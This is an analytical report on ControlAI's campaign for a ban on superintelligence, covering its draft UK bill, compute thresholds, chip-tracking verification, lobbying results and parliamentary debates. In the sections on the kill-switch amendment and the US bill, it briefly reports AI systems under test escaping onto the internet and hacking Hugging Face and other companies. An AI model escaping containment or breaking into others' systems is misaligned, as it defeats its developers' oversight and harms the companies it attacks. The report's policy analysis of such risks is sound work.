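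The draft law gives one politician, the Home Secretary, a great deal of technical discretion, though the minister answers to Parliament. The brief on licences proposed an independent regulator with a scientific advisory group, but the draft only lets the Home Secretary delegate enforcement to a public authority. The draft also binds the government and has no exemption for defence, so a military project to make AI better at designing weapons could be illegal.

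The draft has no procedure for lifting the ban short of repeal. It defines superintelligence by what a system can do, so the ban would still apply if engineers found a reliable way to control such a system. Some of what ControlAI hopes for in Phase 2 might therefore require Parliament to change the law. The argument for requiring a new vote is that legislators would have to judge the evidence of safety when it exists, instead of guessing now what would persuade them. However, the draft doesn't require such evidence before a future majority lifts the ban.

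### Rules that cover too much or too little

*A Narrow Path* drew early criticism for its rule against AIs that improve AIs. One reader argued online that the rule would prevent few additional dangers, and would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to be useful. ControlAI answered that the rule applied only to "found systems", meaning AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than code written by people, and so affected a very small subset of AI activity. But a commenter pointed out that developers use optimisation to find the numbers inside ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

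The critics were right about which systems the phrase covers. ControlAI could still say that the rule restricts only one use of those systems, but that defence weakens as AI companies rely more on AI for their own research. The draft bill handles the problem better, because it lets AI help with AI research as long as people approve each stage.

Compute thresholds have the opposite weakness, which is that they can miss dangerous models. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and monitoring large data centres does little to stop people from inventing those algorithms. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) replies that this progress is gradual and not a way to evade the rules. With any given method, using less compute generally produces a weaker model. That is true at any one moment, but more capable models still fall below a fixed threshold each year,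 and algorithms may improve faster as AI does more of the research.

The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using compute thresholds to trigger closer scrutiny and updating them regularly. ControlAI's proposals partly follow this advice. The board in its licensing plan could change the thresholds, and the draft bill's rules on skills apply regardless of how much compute a developer uses. A regulator would still have to know that a small model exists before testing it.

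### Other countries

The draft applies only if a substantial part of the work takes place in Britain. It would cover a company that directs its research from London while its computers run abroad, but not an American or Chinese laboratory that does all its work in its own country. Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would threaten the country that built it as much as the rest of the world. On that view, Britain would gain something from a ban even if no other country adopted one, because a disaster would not begin in Britain, but the ban would not protect it from a disaster that began elsewhere.

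The draft law would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban on superintelligence, with inspections and measures to induce other countries to join. The minister would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament every year. The minister would only be required to try to secure the ban, because a UK law cannot make other governments agree.

China is a hard case for the international part of the plan. ControlAI wants national regulators to be independent of politicians, but the Communist Party and favoured companies can put pressure on Chinese regulators. Local officials may also protect an AI company that brings investment to their region. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent in its own inspectors. If China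 learns to make enough advanced chips for itself, it will lose less by leaving a treaty. The United States could also be tempted to leave.

Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* summarises an entry from a June 2025 hackathon on the plan. In it, Gideon Daniel Giftson T similarly found that states needed more reasons to sign, and proposed oversight that starts where chips are made.

Verification could make up for some of this distrust. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes it as one party's ability to attest to what another has done, such as how it trained a model or how much compute it used. China already accepts international inspectors in its civil nuclear industry, although its nuclear regulators are not independent of the Party. For AI, inspectors would need something physical to count, most obviously chips.

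*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) builds on this idea. The proposed agreement would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, by limiting the size of training runs, tracking AI chips and checking what their owners use them for. Hiding a large training run would then require hiding thousands of chips, which is harder than misleading a local regulator. As the paper acknowledges, the agreement has serious drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and inspections could leak secrets. It would also create some openings for authoritarian control, though fewer, according to the paper, than the present course does.

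The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* shows how the checks might work. Rodriguez and Cox attribute it to a team led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and describe it as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. In *Introducing Plan A*, each country sends auditors to the other's data centres and chip factories until each can be confident that at least 98.5% of the other's chips are at sites it can audit.

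That may not be enough. If a country owned ten million chips as fast as an H100, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000 chips. Together at one site, running at 40% of their top speed, they could complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about two days. A site that large would be hard to hide, but smaller ones would be easier, and research into better algorithms needs far fewer chips. Tracking chips would therefore make cheating much harder for a country building bigger models, but only slightly harder for one developing better algorithms.

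Browne argues that self-interest might keep some countries from cheating. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons, which give their owner an advantage. The argument fails for a government that believes it can keep control of superintelligence. The speaker also notes that the AI market and its perceived rewards are very large, which gives governments and companies strong reasons to believe they can keep control.

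A worldwide ban may also be too much to ask for at the start. The GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* argues that states almost never begin with a comprehensive regime for a new technology. Civil aviation and nuclear safety began with narrow, practical measures, and for AI these could be incident reports and tests before release. Rivals could probably agree on such measures more easily than on a ban. But starting this way may take too long for ControlAI, which thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. Incident reports would not stop anyone from building it.

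## How ControlAI lobbies legislators, and with what result

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI. According to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026, the group had between 9 and 15 full-time staff in 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom lobbied British parliamentarians. Its funding is harder to trace. A summary of The Guardian's *Scores of UK Parliamentarians Join Call to Regulate Most Powerful AI Systems* (2025) names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as a supporter of the campaign, but that does not establish who pays for it.

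ControlAI calls its strategy the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then try to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a public position. In Britain, most of its publicly known work has been private briefings of MPs and peers.

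### From a cold email to a bill

ControlAI began its British campaign at the end of 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Its advisers write to parliamentarians who have never dealt with the group, offer a briefing on the risk of extinction, and ask them to sign a short statement. ControlAI then encourages signatories to speak publicly and, finally, to act in Parliament through a debate, an amendment or a bill.

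Parliamentarians who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* accept that leading scientists and company heads have called extinction risk from AI a global priority. They agree that specialised AI benefits growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

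The promise comes from Labour's 2024 manifesto. According to a House of Lords Library briefing, the King's Speech repeated it in July 2024, and in March 2025 a minister said that a public consultation would follow. By December 2025 the government had not published a bill, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". A Labour MP could still sign the statement without departing from the party's manifesto, which makes it a much easier request than support for a ban.

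ControlAI also has an online tool for writing to representatives, and local chapters for people who want to do more. Its mailing list has over 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in Britain. The emails seem to have had little effect, although ControlAI tells visitors to its homepage that lawmakers support it partly because of thousands of messages "from people like you". British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these produced between five and ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. Meetings with politicians who had not already signed produced about one signature for every two politicians.

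The rest of ControlAI's public work is with the media. Its staff brief journalists and video creators and help them make material about superintelligence, because ControlAI thinks the danger has to become common knowledge before governments will prevent it.

### How fast the signatures came

By 5 May 2026, after 16 months, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Staff had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. At that rate, even 160 meetings with non-supporters would account for only about 78 signatures, so several dozen people probably signed by email or before their meeting.

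lgonza and the co-author compared this with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top for speed of recruitment, and that giving it more money was among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied some of the figures and commented on a draft. The post discloses these ties and invites criticism.

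ControlAI ranks well largely because the comparison counts peers and members of the devolved legislatures as well as MPs. Among MPs alone, ControlAI recruited at the same rate as Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, and more slowly than two of the other campaigns.

| Campaign | MPs | Period | MPs per year | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | about 46 | 16 months | 35 | Signed the campaign statement |
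| Zero Hour | 192 | about 5.5 years | 35 | Backed the climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 | about 12 months | 87 | Backed a referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | Signed a parliamentary motion on climate change |

These rates are also unfair to ControlAI in some ways. Before the People's Pledge began, 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth, which ran the Big Ask, had 10 to 20 people working on Parliament. Signing a motion also commits an MP to very little. ControlAI, by contrast, was raising a danger few politicians had heard of. When it started, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on extinction from AI.

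Some of the other comparisons are too loose to be very useful. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected pledges from 1,152 local councillors through an online form, while Results UK, an anti-poverty charity, counts members of the parliamentary groups it has supported over 40 years. The Big Ask is a more useful comparison because it ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI's team of three has recruited supporters quickly, but its campaign has not produced a comparable law.

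### The debates in the House of Lords

On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative signatory, opened a short debate on keeping advanced AI controllable. He thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban.

Other signatories had different priorities, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Baroness Kidron spoke mostly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister, wanted an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence and better coordination of global standards. Neither asked for a ban, but Lord Goldsmith wanted one until people know how to control superintelligence. Baroness Ritchie said she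 understood from ControlAI's briefings that no technical solution was in sight, and asked the minister for the government's view. Her speech illustrates how much a legislator may rely on the campaign for a technical judgement.

Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 models, and doubted that one bill could cover everything. The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this approach gave the developers of general AI a free pass. Leong replied that the government was still working out at which level to regulate.

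Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour signatory who also thanked ControlAI, asked about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He argued that states had agreed arms treaties in worse times, including the nuclear agreements of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also cited the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Britain had settled the moral question before the technology arrived, and later gained from having clear rules. Clement-Jones added that regulating AI by its use would fail once a system was more intelligent than its regulator.

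Several peers disagreed, according to the Parallel Parliament transcript. Lord Tarassenko said that after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, he believed a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on whether to compel companies to open their models for safety testing. Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would not work, and favoured measured regulation in cooperation with other countries. Baroness Neville-Jones considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president.

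Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. He worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build it first if the West restricted its own development. This is a good argument against a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had not proposed one. Markham also overstated what a terrorist group could do now, since training the most capable models takes enormous data centres.

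Baroness Lloyd, replying for the government, described much the same policy as Leong had. She said that ministers were prepared to take further action but would not speculate about legislation, and she did not say whether Britain would seek a moratorium. On 3 February another signatory, Baroness Berger, asked when superintelligence would arrive. According to Parallel Parliament, Leong told her that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national security. ControlAI's supporters had raised the subject with ministers repeatedly within a month, without any visible change in policy.

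### The kill-switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Sobel had drafted it with ControlAI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that was reasonably likely to disrupt critical infrastructure on a large scale, seriously weaken national security or cause severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

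Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, including John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. According to ControlAI, the amendment could have put the first definition of superintelligence into law.

The Commons had not considered NC12 by early May. In July, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel encouraged the House of Lords to take it forward in the autumn, which suggests that MPs had not added it to the bill. He had a new argument for it, OpenAI's admission that AI systems under test had escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He conceded that a kill switch had limits.

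### Canada and the United States

ControlAI's Canadian campaign openly seeks a ban, which goes further than the British statement. By June 2026 one staff member had met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. lgonza credits these meetings with several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. More than 30 Canadian lawmakers support the campaign, according to ControlAI. That is a smaller share of those briefed than in Britain. Lawmakers may be less willing to endorse a ban, but the campaign was new and some may not have decided yet.

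In the United States, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff of its own. It also works in Germany, and says it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the four countries.

On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would impose a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause lasting until a new federal regulator had set safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. ABC News reported in *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) that the sponsors unveiled the bill later that month.

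There is no evidence that ControlAI had a part in this bill. Pinsent Masons reports that the group was working with legislators abroad on similar bans, and it may have briefed the sponsors' offices, but neither would show that it influenced the text. The announcement from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not mention ControlAI. Its main reason for the bill is that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had recently hacked into other companies.

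The bill is unlikely to pass while Republicans who favour faster AI development control Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban, and suggests that even a failed bill would show that he sees an audience for a ban.

### Alex Sobel's bill

Sobel introduced ControlAI's British bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows a backbench MP to make a short speech for a new law. The government refused to support it the same day. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers thought a ban was not the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Kendall had preferred targeted action nine months earlier, so the bill probably did not cause the government's interest in narrower measures.

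Three days later ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

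The Commons scheduled the second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November, though this does not guarantee a debate. The Commons considers most private members' bills on Fridays, starting with those of MPs who won priority in a ballot, and a single objection can block any bill it does not reach in time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose bills without government backing to raise awareness. Sobel wrote in July that his bill might not deliver an international agreement on its own but would make the government reckon with the threat.

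On 30 November Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which leaves Sobel's bill without the government support it would need.

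There is no evidence that ControlAI shaped the proposal, although the letter and the speech both concern the G20. Britain was due to hold the G20 presidency anyway, and ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office by May 2026, before Burnham took over. The compact also leaves out the ban the letter's signatories wanted.

### What the signatures mean

ControlAI says on its homepage that more than 125 British lawmakers support its campaign to prevent extinction. The claim appears close to its demand for a prohibition, so a visitor could easily conclude that all of them want a ban. The House of Lords Library more carefully separates the call for regulation from ControlAI's own wish for a prohibition. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Berger as leading the effort. Berger defines success as investment in British AI, formal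 recognition of the threat, and guardrails.

The September letter is a much better measure of support for a ban, because its 70 or more signatories backed a specific bill after the government had rejected it. Their number is not far below the 93 Westminster parliamentarians who had signed the milder statement by May, so many of the earlier signatories probably held stronger views than its wording required. But the two groups are not necessarily the same people.

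### Access to ministers

Ministers decide what a government does, though backbenchers can embarrass it. Using official disclosures for the last quarter of 2024 and all of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, compared with about one with ControlAI. At the technology department, industry voices outnumbered others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

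Miotti blames industry lobbying for governments' "timid approach", according to CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025). He also discusses comparisons with tobacco regulation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence*. The meeting counts alone do not prove undue influence, as lgonza accepts, because ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. But they do show a weakness in ControlAI's approach, which has concentrated on the areas where its opponents put the least effort. When peers asked about AI legislation in July 2026, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

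ControlAI can answer that a small group has little chance of matching the companies' access to ministers, while any MP can agree to a meeting. Backbenchers also become ministers, and many former ministers have signed. But this route is slow, and ControlAI thinks little time is left.

### Creators, celebrities and donors

ControlAI says the public should decide about superintelligence, and it also works to change public opinion. Its list of press coverage includes an April 2026 Washington Post article on influencers who warn of AI doom. People who watch a favourite creator explain the danger may not realise that a campaign helped with the video. Clear disclosure would solve most of this problem, though it would not make the video balanced.

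The actor Stephen Fry and the historian Yuval Noah Harari have endorsed ControlAI's campaign, and Fry urged MPs to introduce its bill. Such endorsements bring attention but are weak evidence of what voters want. Wealthy backers would also make it awkward for the campaign to complain that a few rich people are deciding humanity's future. Its best reply is that its opponents have far more money and that independent polls show public unease about AI.

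### Whether asking for a ban costs support for milder rules

A demand for a ban could make ordinary regulation look extreme by association, or use up the little time Parliament gives to AI. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, said in the January debate that he hoped the government would not suppress superintelligence, then spent most of his speech on how to regulate AI. He thought that question was more important, and the ban distracted from it.

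The same debate gives some reason to doubt that the downside is large. Tarassenko and Patel rejected a moratorium but still wanted new rules, and Neville-Jones called for companies to report what they were doing with AI. ControlAI also limits the risk by asking for regulation first and a ban later. That order makes it easier for cautious politicians to join, but it also lets critics question what the 125 signatures mean.
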